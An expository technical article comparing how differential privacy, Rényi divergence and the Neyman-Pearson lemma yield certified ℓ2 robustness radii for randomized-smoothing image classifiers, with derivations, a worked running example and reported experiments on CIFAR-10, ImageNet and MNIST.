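# Certified radii for smoothed classifiers: differential privacy, information-theoretic and Neyman-Pearson methods compared

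## Smoothed classifiers and what a certified radius claims

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose answers provably withstand small changes to the input. It takes an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network, runs it on many noisy copies of an input, and returns the class that comes up most often. The frequencies of the classes then yield a certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input can alter the answer. Several proofs derive a radius from these frequencies. One uses differential privacy, a theory of how much a randomized computation can reveal about its data. Another uses Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A third uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result on the best test between two hypotheses. For the same frequencies, these three proofs give different radii.

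An image classifier can be right about nearly every picture in a test set and still fail when an adversary alters one by an amount that a person would not notice. Such a change is called an adversarial perturbation. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis et al., 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car that mistakes a stop sign for a yield sign because of a small sticker on it. Adversarial perturbations are easy to find, because the adversary can use much the same gradient descent that trains the network. Researchers have proposed many defences that worked against the attacks known at the time, but stronger attacks have broken most of them. A certified defence is meant to end this cycle with a proof that covers every perturbation up to a given size, whichever attack produces it.

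Size here means the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of norm 1 can turn one black pixel white, change 100 pixels by 25/255 each, or change 1000 pixels by 8/255 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

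Let x be the clean input. The base classifier f is the ordinary classifier that runs on noisy copies of x. The noise, written ξ, is Gaussian: every coordinate of x receives an independent random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output under this noise:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P[f(x + ξ) = c]

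The most likely class is A, with probability p_A, and the runner-up is B, with probability p_B. An adversary adds a perturbation v to x. R is a certified radius at x if a proof shows that g(x + v) = A for every v with ℓ2 norm below R.

For a neural network, p_A and p_B cannot be computed exactly. In practice, p_A stands for a lower bound and p_B for an upper bound, both estimated by random sampling with a small probability of error.

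The method works because the cloud of noisy copies around x + v overlaps heavily with the cloud around x when v is small relative to σ, the spread of the noise in any single direction. The base classifier then returns each class at similar rates on the two clouds, however erratic it is at single points. The full noise vector is far longer than the perturbation, but its length does not determine the overlap. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so at σ = 0.5 a typical noise vector has a norm of about 194, while the radii that Cohen and colleagues report for such images lie between 0.5 and 3.

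A certified radius guarantees only that g's prediction stays the same within it. The prediction may be wrong, and f may change its answer anywhere. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) points out that a certificate bounds the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted class, for attacked inputs as well as clean ones. If an adversary has already pushed an image far enough into the wrong class, the wrong answer can also be certified. The paper gives the example of a classifier that outputs one fixed class with probability 0.75 on every input, so that every input gets a certificate even though the classifier is useless. A radius in the ℓ2 norm also gives little assurance against rotations and other transformations that change many pixels by large amounts.

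### The worst case over all base classifiers

The sampling gives information about f on the cloud around x. The certificate has to say something about f on the cloud around x + v, where nobody has sampled and where the adversary may choose any v within the radius. All three methods therefore answer the same question. Among all base classifiers with the observed p_A and p_B on the noisy clean input, how low can the probability of class A fall, and how high can that of the runner-up rise, once the input shifts by v? As an optimisation problem it has two parts:

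lowest(v) = the minimum over all f of P[f(x + v + ξ) = A], subject to P[f(x + ξ) = A] ≥ p_A

highest(v) = the maximum over all f of P[f(x + v + ξ) = B], subject to P[f(x + ξ) = B] ≤ p_B

B can be any class other than A, since p_B bounds them all. If lowest(v) exceeds highest(v) for every v with norm below R, then R is a certified radius. A method that doesn't solve the problem exactly can use a lower bound on lowest(v) and an upper bound on highest(v) instead, but this gives a smaller radius.

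Let h(z) be the probability that f outputs class A on the input z, which is 0 or 1 if f is deterministic. The quantity to minimise is the average of h weighted by the density of the noise around x + v, and the quantity in the constraint is the same average weighted by the density around x. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, therefore describe the worst case as a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, one value of h for each possible input.

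In this problem f is a variable, and the trained network enters only through the two numbers p_A and p_B. Changing its layers, weights or activation functions would not change the radius if those two numbers stayed the same. This is why *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* can describe smoothing as needing only black-box access, meaning the ability to run the network and read its output.

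One could in principle search a smaller set of functions. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) sets up the problem for a general class of functions that contains the real classifier. If the class contains only the real classifier, the bound is exact, but computing it requires finding the worst perturbation of a large neural network, which is computationally infeasible. If the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1, it includes the real classifier and the minimum often has a closed form, but the worst case may be a classifier that no one would ever train. Cohen and colleagues accept this drawback because it is unclear which assumptions about good behaviour, if any, modern networks satisfy.

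### The likelihood ratio in one dimension

The running example for comparing the methods uses Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1. The base classifier therefore outputs class A on 90% of noisy copies. The example assigns the other 10% entirely to the runner-up. This is the least favourable assumption, since those outputs might instead be spread over hundreds of classes.

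Calculations with Gaussian noise use the normal distribution function Φ. For a number t, Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. The inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the cut-off t. In the running example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a draw falls below 1.28 with probability of about 0.9. By symmetry, Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28.

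Now draw a line through x in the direction of v and measure positions t along it in units of σ. The noisy copies of the clean input form a bell curve centred on 0. Those of the perturbed input form an identical bell curve centred on μ, where the shift μ is the norm of v divided by σ. At any point on the line, the likelihood ratio is the height of the second curve divided by the height of the first:

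likelihood ratio at t = exp(μt − μ²/2)

The ratio equals 1 halfway between the two centres, where the curves cross. It is below 1 to the left, where a noisy copy is more likely to have come from the clean input, and above 1 to the right, where it grows without limit. With μ = 1, it is 0.22 at t = −1 and 4.5 at t = 2.

One dimension is enough even for an image with 150,000 coordinates, because the noise around x and the noise around x + v have the same distribution in every direction at right angles to v. Those directions cancel out of the ratio, so it depends only on a point's position along v, as the algebra in Cohen and colleagues' appendix confirms.

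The picture shows why the class frequencies around the clean input do not determine the frequencies after a shift. All three base classifiers in the table output class A with probability 0.9 around the clean input. The last column gives this probability after a shift of μ = 1.

| Where the base classifier outputs class A | Clean input | Perturbed input |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere to the left of t = 1.28 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
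| Depends only on directions at right angles to v | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Everywhere to the right of t = −1.28 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

The classifier in the first row loses the most because it outputs class A exactly where the likelihood ratio is low. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the least robust classifier as one that outputs the class where noise around the clean input is likely to land and noise around the perturbed input is not. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) expresses this as a threshold, with class A wherever the ratio is below some constant and another class elsewhere. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, proved later, states that no classifier can do worse. If the whole region to the right of 1.28 belongs to the runner-up, the runner-up's probability rises from 0.10 to 0.39. Class A still leads by 0.61 to 0.39, so a perturbation of norm σ cannot change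 the smoothed prediction in the running example.

### Sound and tight certificates

A certificate is sound if the smoothed classifier is always at least as robust as certified. A prediction is safe against every perturbation that a sound certificate covers, and it may also be safe against others. Exact methods determine whether a given network's prediction is safe or unsafe, but Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that none had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations.

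A certificate remains sound when it uses bounds in place of exact probabilities. Suppose class A comes up with probability 0.93, but we know only that the probability is at least 0.9. The search for the worst case then covers more base classifiers than necessary, so the certified radius can shrink but not grow.

A certificate is tight if it is sound and no method could enlarge it without more information about the base classifier. The first row of the table gives an example. From p_A = 0.9 alone, a method might prove that class A keeps a probability of at least 0.55 after a shift of μ = 1. That bound is sound but loose, because 0.61 is also provable. A bound of 0.65 would be unsound, because there is a classifier with p_A = 0.9 whose probability for class A falls to 0.61 after the shift, and knowing only p_A doesn't rule it out.

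Tightness therefore depends on what is known about the classifier, which here is only p_A and p_B. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) states the same condition, describing Neyman-Pearson certification as the tightest "given only prediction probability" under the smoothing noise. A tight certificate can still understate a particular classifier's robustness by any amount. For example, suppose a base classifier ignores its input and outputs class A with probability 0.9 and class B with probability 0.1. No perturbation changes the smoothed prediction, so the true radius is infinite. The tight certificate is still finite because the classifier in the first row has the same p_A and p_B.

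A certified radius can therefore fall short of the network's true robustness for two reasons. A loose proof certifies a smaller radius than the frequencies support, and a better proof corrects this without more information about the network. Even a tight certificate can understate the true robustness, and only more information about the network can reduce that gap. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) argues on these grounds that the known limitations of smoothing come from how certificates gather and use information, rather than from smoothing itself. Comparing the three methods on the same p_A and p_B measures only the loss from loose proofs.

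### The order of events

Several groups had already used random noise as a defence, without proofs, when Lecuyer and colleagues made PixelDP public in February 2018. They treated the pixels of an image as the records of a database and applied inequalities from differential privacy. By their account, PixelDP was the first certified defence to scale to networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Later in 2018, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced this analysis with one based on Rényi divergence and certified larger perturbations. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues showed that both guarantees were loose and proved a tight one for Gaussian noise in the ℓ2 norm. They called the method randomized smoothing instead of PixelDP because their proof no longer involved differential privacy. They used the tight guarantee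 to certify an ImageNet classifier as correct on 49 percent of test images under every perturbation of ℓ2 norm below 0.5.

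## Certificates from differential privacy

Differential privacy lets an organisation publish statistics about people without exposing any one of them. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. Someone who knows every patient's record except one can work out the remaining patient's diagnosis from the exact count. If the hospital adds random noise to the count, any published figure is almost as likely with that patient's record as without it, so the figure reveals little about the patient. A certificate for a smoothed classifier needs a guarantee of the same form, that each class is almost as likely after a small perturbation of the image as before it.

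### An image as a database

Let M be a randomized computation that takes a database as input. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two databases d and d′ that differ in one record and for every set S of possible outputs,

P[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

The parameter ε limits the factor by which a probability can grow between the two databases, and δ adds a fixed allowance. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, an output with probability 0.20 on one database has a probability of at most 1.105 × 0.20 + 0.01, or about 0.23, on the other. Because the definition also holds with d and d′ swapped, it gives a lower bound too, which is about 0.17 in this example.

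Gaussian noise requires a nonzero δ because its likelihood ratio is unbounded, so no finite factor e^ε bounds the ratio at every output. If μ is small, the ratio exceeds e^ε only with small probability, and δ accounts for those outputs.

For images, whose pixels serve as the records, Lecuyer and colleagues replace "differ in one record" with a distance, and count two images as neighbours if the ℓ2 norm of their difference is at most R. Privacy theory already allowed such distances. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) also multiplies ε by the distance, so the permitted factor grows with the size of the perturbation. In either form, the guarantee applies to the pixels of one input at prediction time. It does not protect the images used to train the network, as *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (Phan, Thai and colleagues, 2020) points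 out.

### From stable scores to a robustness condition

In PixelDP, the base classifier gives every class a score between 0 and 1, and the smoothed classifier picks the class with the highest average score under noise. If the base classifier names a single class, that class scores 1 and the others score 0, so a class's average score is the frequency with which it is named. Lecuyer and colleagues tried both kinds of output. The 0-or-1 scores gave higher certified accuracy because they push the averages further apart and allow tighter sampling bounds.

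The first step of the proof is a lemma about averages. Let s(x) be the random score of one class on a noisy copy of x, and suppose the scores satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy for all perturbations v of norm up to R. Then

E[s(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[s(x + v)] + δ

where E stands for the average over the noise. The proof rests on a standard identity: the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve that gives, for each threshold t, the probability of exceeding t.

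1. By the identity, E[s(x)] = ∫₀¹ P[s(x) > t] dt.
2. "The score exceeds t" is a set of outputs, so the privacy inequality applies at each t: P[s(x) > t] ≤ e^ε · P[s(x + v) > t] + δ.
3. Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the first term on the right into e^ε · E[s(x + v)]. The second stays δ, because the interval has length 1.

If the scores ran from 0 to some other maximum b, the last term would be bδ.

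Now write p_A and p_B for the averages of the top class and the runner-up at x, and p_A′ and p_B′ for the same averages at x + v. The lemma holds in both directions, since x and x + v are neighbours of each other. Applied to class A, it gives p_A ≤ e^ε p_A′ + δ, which rearranges to a lower bound:

p_A′ ≥ e^(−ε) (p_A − δ)

Applied to class B with the two inputs swapped, it gives an upper bound:

p_B′ ≤ e^ε p_B + δ

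These bounds stand in for lowest(v) and highest(v), the exact solutions of the worst-case problem. The prediction cannot change if the lower bound exceeds the upper one:

e^(−ε) (p_A − δ) > e^ε p_B + δ

Multiplying both sides by e^ε and moving δ to the right gives the robustness condition of PixelDP:

p_A > e^(2ε) p_B + (1 + e^ε) δ

The factor e^(2ε) appears because the proof uses the privacy inequality twice, once to limit how far class A's score can fall and once to limit how far class B's score can rise.

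### Why δ is not a failure probability

The robustness condition holds with certainty for every δ, so δ = 0.05 does not mean that a certificate is wrong one time in twenty. Readers might infer that error rate because writers on privacy often describe δ as the chance that the guarantee breaks. Phan and colleagues, for example, call it a "broken probability".

The reason is that the smoothed classifier depends on scores averaged over all the noise, and each score lies between 0 and 1. Even in the worst case, the rare noisy copies could change an average by no more than δ, and the term (1 + e^ε) δ fully accounts for this change. If p_A and p_B were known exactly, the certificate would be deterministic. It can be wrong only when random samples replace the exact averages. The probability of this failure is η, which more samples can make as small as desired.

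This also explains why PixelDP can work with values of δ that are too large to protect people's privacy. A computation that publishes each record with probability 0.07 satisfies the privacy definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.07. That risk would be unacceptable for hospital records, but a certificate can still hold if the gap between p_A and p_B is large enough to offset the effect of δ.

### Post-processing and noise at an inner layer

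So far the proof has assumed that the network's scores are differentially private, which would be infeasible to check directly for a large network. PixelDP avoids this check by using post-processing, the property that any further computation on the output of an (ε, δ)-private computation is also (ε, δ)-private.

To prove this, suppose M produces an intermediate result and T turns it into a final one. The final result lies in a set S exactly when the intermediate result lies in the set of values that T maps into S. The privacy inequality holds for every set of intermediate results, so it holds for this one. If T uses random numbers of its own, the inequality holds for each draw of them and therefore for the probabilities averaged over all draws.

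In the simplest design, M adds Gaussian noise to the image and T is the whole network. Only M has to be differentially private, and that depends only on the noise. The proof therefore covers any architecture, as long as no later layer receives the clean image.

The noise can also go deeper into the network. Let u(x) be the output of the layers before the noise. Their sensitivity Δ is the largest factor by which they can stretch the distance between two inputs:

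Δ = the maximum of ‖u(x) − u(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ over all pairs x ≠ x′

A perturbation of norm R moves u(x) by at most ΔR. Noise of standard deviation σ at that layer therefore gives the same privacy guarantee as noise of σ/Δ on the image itself. For a linear layer, Δ is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, which is easy to compute. For a chain of layers, the product of their sensitivities is an upper bound, but it becomes looser with every layer. Lecuyer and colleagues found that common layers such as batch normalisation do not fit this analysis. They recommend placing the noise early, since post-processing by the remaining layers preserves the guarantee.

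During training, gradient descent can make noise of a fixed size negligible relative to the signal by scaling up the weights in the layers before it. This increases Δ by the same factor, so the guarantee is lost. PixelDP prevents this by projecting those weights back after each training step, which keeps Δ at 1.

*Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong without such a bound. Vision transformers cut an image into patches, convert each patch into a vector with a linear layer, and process the vectors with self-attention. Standard self-attention has no finite sensitivity over all possible inputs, so Yan and colleagues add the noise after the linear layer and hold that layer's sensitivity at 1. As a check, they also tried adding it after the first attention block, using photographs of house numbers.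 Accuracy stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they added, because the network had learned to compensate for it during training. This result certifies no robustness, because Δ has no bound at that point in the network.

### The radius from the classical Gaussian calibration

The robustness condition contains ε and δ but no radius. The link comes from a classical result about Gaussian noise. For noise on the image itself, where Δ = 1, the result guarantees (ε, δ)-differential privacy for all pairs of inputs within distance R if

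σ = R · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε, with ε at most 1

A privacy engineer would choose ε and δ and calculate the noise from them. For a certificate, σ is already fixed and R is the unknown. The appendix of Cohen and colleagues derives the radius in three steps. The first solves the calibration for δ:

δ = 1.25 · exp(−σ²ε² / (2R²))

A larger radius therefore requires a larger δ. The second step inserts this δ into the robustness condition:

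p_A − e^(2ε) p_B > 1.25 (1 + e^ε) · exp(−σ²ε² / (2R²))

The right side is positive, so the inequality can hold only if the left side is positive too, which means that ε must be below ½ ln(p_A/p_B). The third step takes logarithms and solves for R:

R < σε / √(2 ln(1.25 (1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B)))

Nothing in the network or the noise depends on ε, which is only a parameter of the proof. Each permitted value gives a valid radius, so the certificate can use the best one:

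R = the supremum over ε of σε / √(2 ln(1.25 (1 + e^ε) / (p_A − e^(2ε) p_B))), where 0 < ε ≤ 1 and ε ≤ ½ ln(p_A/p_B)

In the running example, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, so half of ln(p_A/p_B) is about 1.10, and the cap of 1 is the stricter limit. The table gives the radius and the δ from the calibration for several values of ε.

| ε | δ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.322 | 0.152σ |
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.274σ |
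| 0.75 | 0.145 | 0.361σ |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.390σ |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.386σ |

The best value of ε is near 0.94, where e^ε is 2.56 and e^(2ε) is 6.55. The denominator inside the logarithm is then 0.9 − 0.655 = 0.245, and the numerator is 1.25 × 3.56 = 4.45. The logarithm of their ratio is 2.90, twice that is 5.80, and its square root is 2.41. Dividing 0.94 by 2.41 gives 0.390. Smaller values of ε give a smaller result because ε is also a factor outside the logarithm. Larger values also reduce the result, because subtracting e^(2ε) p_B then leaves too small a gap between the classes.

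At this radius, the lower bound on class A's probability, (0.9 − 0.069)/2.56, meets the upper bound on class B's, 2.56 × 0.1 + 0.069, at about 0.325. No base classifier comes close to either bound. For the least robust classifier in the one-dimensional picture, a shift of 0.39 leaves class A at 0.81 and class B at 0.19. That picture also showed that a perturbation of norm σ is harmless, so the certificate covers less than two fifths of a distance that is provably safe. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) describes bounds of this kind as "sound but slack".

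### A ceiling of 0.570σ

The formula also has an upper limit that no classifier can pass. Since p_A is at most 1 and p_B at least 0, the denominator inside the logarithm is at most 1. For a given ε, the radius is therefore at most

σε / √(2 ln(1.25 (1 + e^ε)))

This expression increases with ε over the permitted range, so it is largest at ε = 1. At that value, 1.25 × 3.718 = 4.648, which has a logarithm of 1.536, so the radius is σ/√3.073, or about 0.570σ.

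A classifier that outputs class A on every noisy copy reaches only this value, although its true radius is infinite. The certified radius levels off well before p_A reaches 1. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 1, with the remaining probability on the runner-up, increases the radius only from 0.555σ to 0.570σ. Any further increase requires more noise, which reduces accuracy.

The ceiling comes from the cap on ε. Without the cap, the radius at p_A = 1 would grow indefinitely with ε, but the calibration doesn't hold for every ε. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that any rule of the form σ = f(δ)/ε fails for large enough ε. For δ = 0.05, the classical rule fails once ε reaches about 6. The cap of 1 is a limit of the classical proof rather than of Gaussian noise. *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) gives an exact condition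 for Gaussian noise at every ε.

### The PixelDP experiments

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each network they chose a perturbation size L and set the noise to give (1, 0.05)-differential privacy at that size. The calibration then gives σ = 2.54L.

For CIFAR-10, they trained a wide residual network with noise added after its first convolution. Retraining a full ImageNet network would have taken a lot of computation, so they instead trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise after its first convolution. They placed it in front of Inception-v3, an existing ImageNet classifier, and fine-tuned Inception for 20,000 steps. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the autoencoder's guarantee extends to the combined system.

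The table gives the accuracy on unattacked test images. The third column is the ceiling of 0.570σ for each noise level.

| L | σ | Ceiling | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0 | – | 95.5% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 93.3% | – |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 87.0% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 70.9% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 2.54 | 1.45 | 44.3% | 37.7% |

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least that radius. On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 reached 59 percent at radius 0.09, and the one with L = 0.3 reached 40 percent at radius 0.2. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP reached about 60 percent at radius 0.1. These radii are small, since changing 100 pixel values by one percent of their range each already gives a perturbation of norm 0.1.

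More noise lowered certified accuracy at small radii and raised it at larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the network with L = 0.3 overtook the one with L = 0.1 at a radius of about 0.14, because the less noisy network cannot certify any radius above its ceiling of 0.145.

The networks withstood much larger perturbations in practice than their certificates guaranteed. Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images with a strong gradient-based method, adapted to the defence by averaging gradients over 20 noise draws. At norm 0.5, the accuracy of the undefended ImageNet classifier fell to 11 percent, while the network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60 percent. At norm 1.5, the figures were 0 and 30 percent. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness and certificates give a lower bound, so the wide gap between them could come from a loose proof, a weak attack or both.

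On CIFAR-10, PixelDP had almost the same accuracy on clean images as a leading uncertified defence from the Madry Lab, which trains the network on adversarial examples (87.0 and 87.3 percent respectively). PixelDP did as well or slightly better under ℓ2 attacks up to a norm of about 1.2. The ℓ2 comparison favours PixelDP, because the Madry network was trained against perturbations with a separate limit on the change to each pixel. Under attacks of that kind, PixelDP was 8 percentage points less accurate at a limit of 0.01 per pixel, and the gap widened as the limit increased.

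The noise added at most 1.5 percent to the training time. Prediction with a certificate took 0.42 seconds per image, 42 times as long as a single run, because it typically needed 300 noise draws.

The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues published in 2019 had 49 percent certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but it used a different network and added noise of σ = 0.25 directly to the image, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the better proof. The limit on the differential-privacy formula does isolate that effect, since at σ = 0.25 the formula cannot certify a radius above 0.143 and so would not certify any of that classifier's predictions at radius 0.5.

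## Certificates from Rényi divergence and other information measures

The differential-privacy proof uses a single cut-off for the likelihood ratio, e^ε, and ignores how the ratio varies below it. An information measure averages some function of the ratio over all points, which gives a single number for how much the distributions of noisy copies around x and x + v differ. Li and colleagues based their certificate on one such measure, the Rényi divergence. Their certificate increases the radius in the running example from 0.390σ to 1.032σ.

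### Kullback-Leibler and Rényi divergence

Let r be the likelihood ratio between the noisy perturbed input and the noisy clean one. The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of its logarithm over noisy copies of the perturbed input:

KL = E_perturbed[ln r]

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. We can read ln r as the evidence that one draw gives for "perturbed" over "clean", so the divergence is the average evidence per draw.

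The Rényi divergence of order α, for α above 1, uses a power of the ratio and averages over noisy copies of the clean input:

D_α = (1/(α − 1)) · ln E_clean[r^α]

Higher orders give more weight to the points where the ratio is large. As α approaches 1, D_α approaches the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Gaussian noise gives a simple formula. In the one-dimensional picture, the ratio at position t is exp(μt − μ²/2), and t is standard normal for noisy copies of the clean input. The calculation uses the fact that the average of exp(ct) is then exp(c²/2) for every number c.

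1. Raising the ratio to the power α gives r^α = exp(αμt − αμ²/2).
2. By the fact above with c = αμ, its average is exp(α²μ²/2 − αμ²/2), which equals exp(α(α − 1)μ²/2).
3. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves D_α = αμ²/2.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is therefore μ²/2. Both divergences are finite even though the ratio has no upper limit, because very large ratios are rare enough for the average to converge, so this proof needs no allowance like δ.

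### The argument of Li and colleagues

The certificate combines three facts:

1. The class probabilities must move by at least a certain divergence before A stops being the most likely class. This minimum depends only on p_A, p_B and α.
2. A perturbation with shift μ moves the cloud of noisy copies by a divergence of αμ²/2.
3. Running a classifier on the noisy copies cannot increase the divergence.

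If αμ²/2 is below the minimum, the class probabilities cannot have moved far enough, so the prediction stays the same.

The third fact is the data-processing inequality. It resembles the post-processing property of differential privacy, and its proof is short. Let p_c and q_c be the probabilities of class c on the clean and the perturbed input. Among the noisy clean copies that f assigns to class c, the average of r is q_c/p_c. The power r^α is a convex function of r, and the average of a convex function is never below the function of the average. The average of r^α over those copies is therefore at least (q_c/p_c)^α. Weighting each class by p_c and adding up gives

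E_clean[r^α] ≥ Σ p_c (q_c/p_c)^α

The left side is the divergence between the two clouds, and the right side is the divergence between the two sets of class probabilities. *CRFL* (2021), which certifies models that many parties train together, states the inequality for every convex function of the ratio and for both random and deterministic transformations.

A classifier can lose some or all of the divergence between the clouds, as the three base classifiers from the one-dimensional picture show. At μ = 1, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is 0.5. The classifier whose probability for class A falls from 0.90 to 0.61 retains a divergence of 0.29. The one whose probability rises to 0.99 retains 0.07, and the one that depends only on directions at right angles to v retains none.

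### The least divergence that changes the top class

It remains to find the minimum in the first fact. Write p for the class probabilities on the clean input and q for any class probabilities that no longer put A alone in first place. The task is to find the q with the smallest divergence from p, which means minimising

Σ p_c (q_c/p_c)^α = Σ p_c^(1−α) q_c^α

Li and colleagues first show that A and B tie in the closest q. If q gives one class more probability than another that is more likely under p, swapping the two values in q lowers the sum. The closest q therefore ranks the classes in the same order as p, as far as the condition on A allows. Since A may not lead alone, it ties with B for first place. The tie is the boundary case because moving a tiny amount of probability from A to B makes B the top class and hardly changes the divergence.

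Let q_tie be the probability that A and B share. Together, they contribute (p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) · q_tie^α to the sum. This simplifies with the generalised mean

M = ((p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)) / 2)^(1/(1−α))

The contribution becomes 2M (q_tie/M)^α, the same as if both classes had probability M on the clean input. M approaches the geometric mean √(p_A p_B) as α approaches 1, equals the harmonic mean at α = 2, and approaches p_B as α grows.

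The only remaining condition is that the probabilities add up to 1. The method of Lagrange multipliers shows that the sum is smallest when q_tie/M and all the other ratios q_c/p_c are equal. Their common value is 1/S, where

S = 1 − p_A − p_B + 2M

Substituting this value gives a sum of S · S^(−α), or S^(1−α). Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives the minimum:

D_α(q‖p) ≥ −ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)

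For example, suppose class A has probability 0.64, class B has 0.16 and the remaining classes share 0.20. In the limit α → 1, M is √(0.64 × 0.16) = 0.32, so S is 0.20 + 0.64 = 0.84. The closest tie gives 0.381 each to A and B and 0.238 to the rest. Its divergence from the original probabilities is −ln 0.84, or about 0.174. The remaining classes gain probability too, because spreading what A loses over all the other classes results in a smaller divergence than giving it all to B.

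### The radius

The prediction is safe if αμ²/2 is below this minimum. Solving for the norm of v gives a certified radius for each α. As with ε in the differential-privacy certificate, the proof can use whichever value gives the largest radius:

R² = the supremum over α > 1 of −(2σ²/α) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)

Cohen and colleagues restate the formula in an appendix but misprint the outer exponent of M as 1 − α instead of 1/(1 − α); the two exponents are equal only at α = 2.

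In the running example, the probabilities of A and B sum to 1, so they can tie only at 0.5 each. The formula then reduces to R² = −(2σ²/α) ln(2M).

| Order α | M | Divergence needed for a tie | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit α → 1 (Kullback-Leibler) | 0.300 | 0.511 | 1.011σ |
| 1.25 | 0.258 | 0.660 | 1.027σ |
| 1.46 | 0.230 | 0.777 | 1.032σ |
| 2 | 0.180 | 1.022 | 1.011σ |
| 3 | 0.141 | 1.269 | 0.920σ |
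| 5 | 0.119 | 1.436 | 0.758σ |
| 10 | 0.108 | 1.532 | 0.554σ |

In the first row, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, and −ln(2 × 0.3) = 0.511. A shift μ produces a Kullback-Leibler divergence of μ²/2, so the radius in units of σ is √(2 × 0.511) = 1.011. The best order, near 1.46, increases the radius by only 2 percent. High orders give smaller radii because the divergence required for a tie levels off at −ln 0.2, or about 1.61, while the divergence between the noise distributions grows in proportion to α.

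As p_A approaches 1 and p_B approaches 0, M approaches 0 and the radius grows without limit, whereas the radius from the classical differential-privacy formula is bounded. At p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the radius is about 1.908σ, compared with 0.555σ from the classical formula.

The Rényi and PixelDP radii depend on the network only through p_A and p_B, so Li and colleagues could compare them without training a network. They computed both radii for a range of probabilities, using grid search to choose the best ε and δ for PixelDP. The Rényi radius was larger throughout this range, and more than twice as large when p_A and p_B were far apart.

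### Why the Rényi radius is not tight

At a distance of 1.032σ, the least robust base classifier in the running example still outputs class A with probability 0.60 and class B with probability 0.40. The certificate extends no further because it cannot rule out a tie at that distance, even though no base classifier with the same p_A and p_B produces one there.

The loss comes from the data-processing inequality, which holds with equality only if the likelihood ratio is constant over the points that f assigns to the same class. With Gaussian noise the ratio changes continuously along the direction of v, so a classifier with a few classes always loses some of the divergence. At this distance and the best order, the proof allows for the full divergence of 0.777 between the two Gaussians, but the outputs of the least robust classifier differ by only about 0.50.

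### Experiments with the Rényi certificate

Li and colleagues combined the certificate with stability training, which adds a loss term that penalises the network when its output on an image differs from its output on a noisy copy. This raises p_A under noise, and therefore the radius. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a network with σ = 0.7 had a certified accuracy of at least 51 percent at radius 1.4.

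They compared their results with those of Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), whose method uses a linear-programming relaxation to compute a bound from the network's weights. The method can train either a single network or a cascade, a sequence of networks that reaches higher certified accuracy. The radii in the table are 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255, or about 0.14, for CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, certified | MNIST, clean | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, clean |
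|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxation, single network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Relaxation, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Smoothing with the Rényi certificate | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

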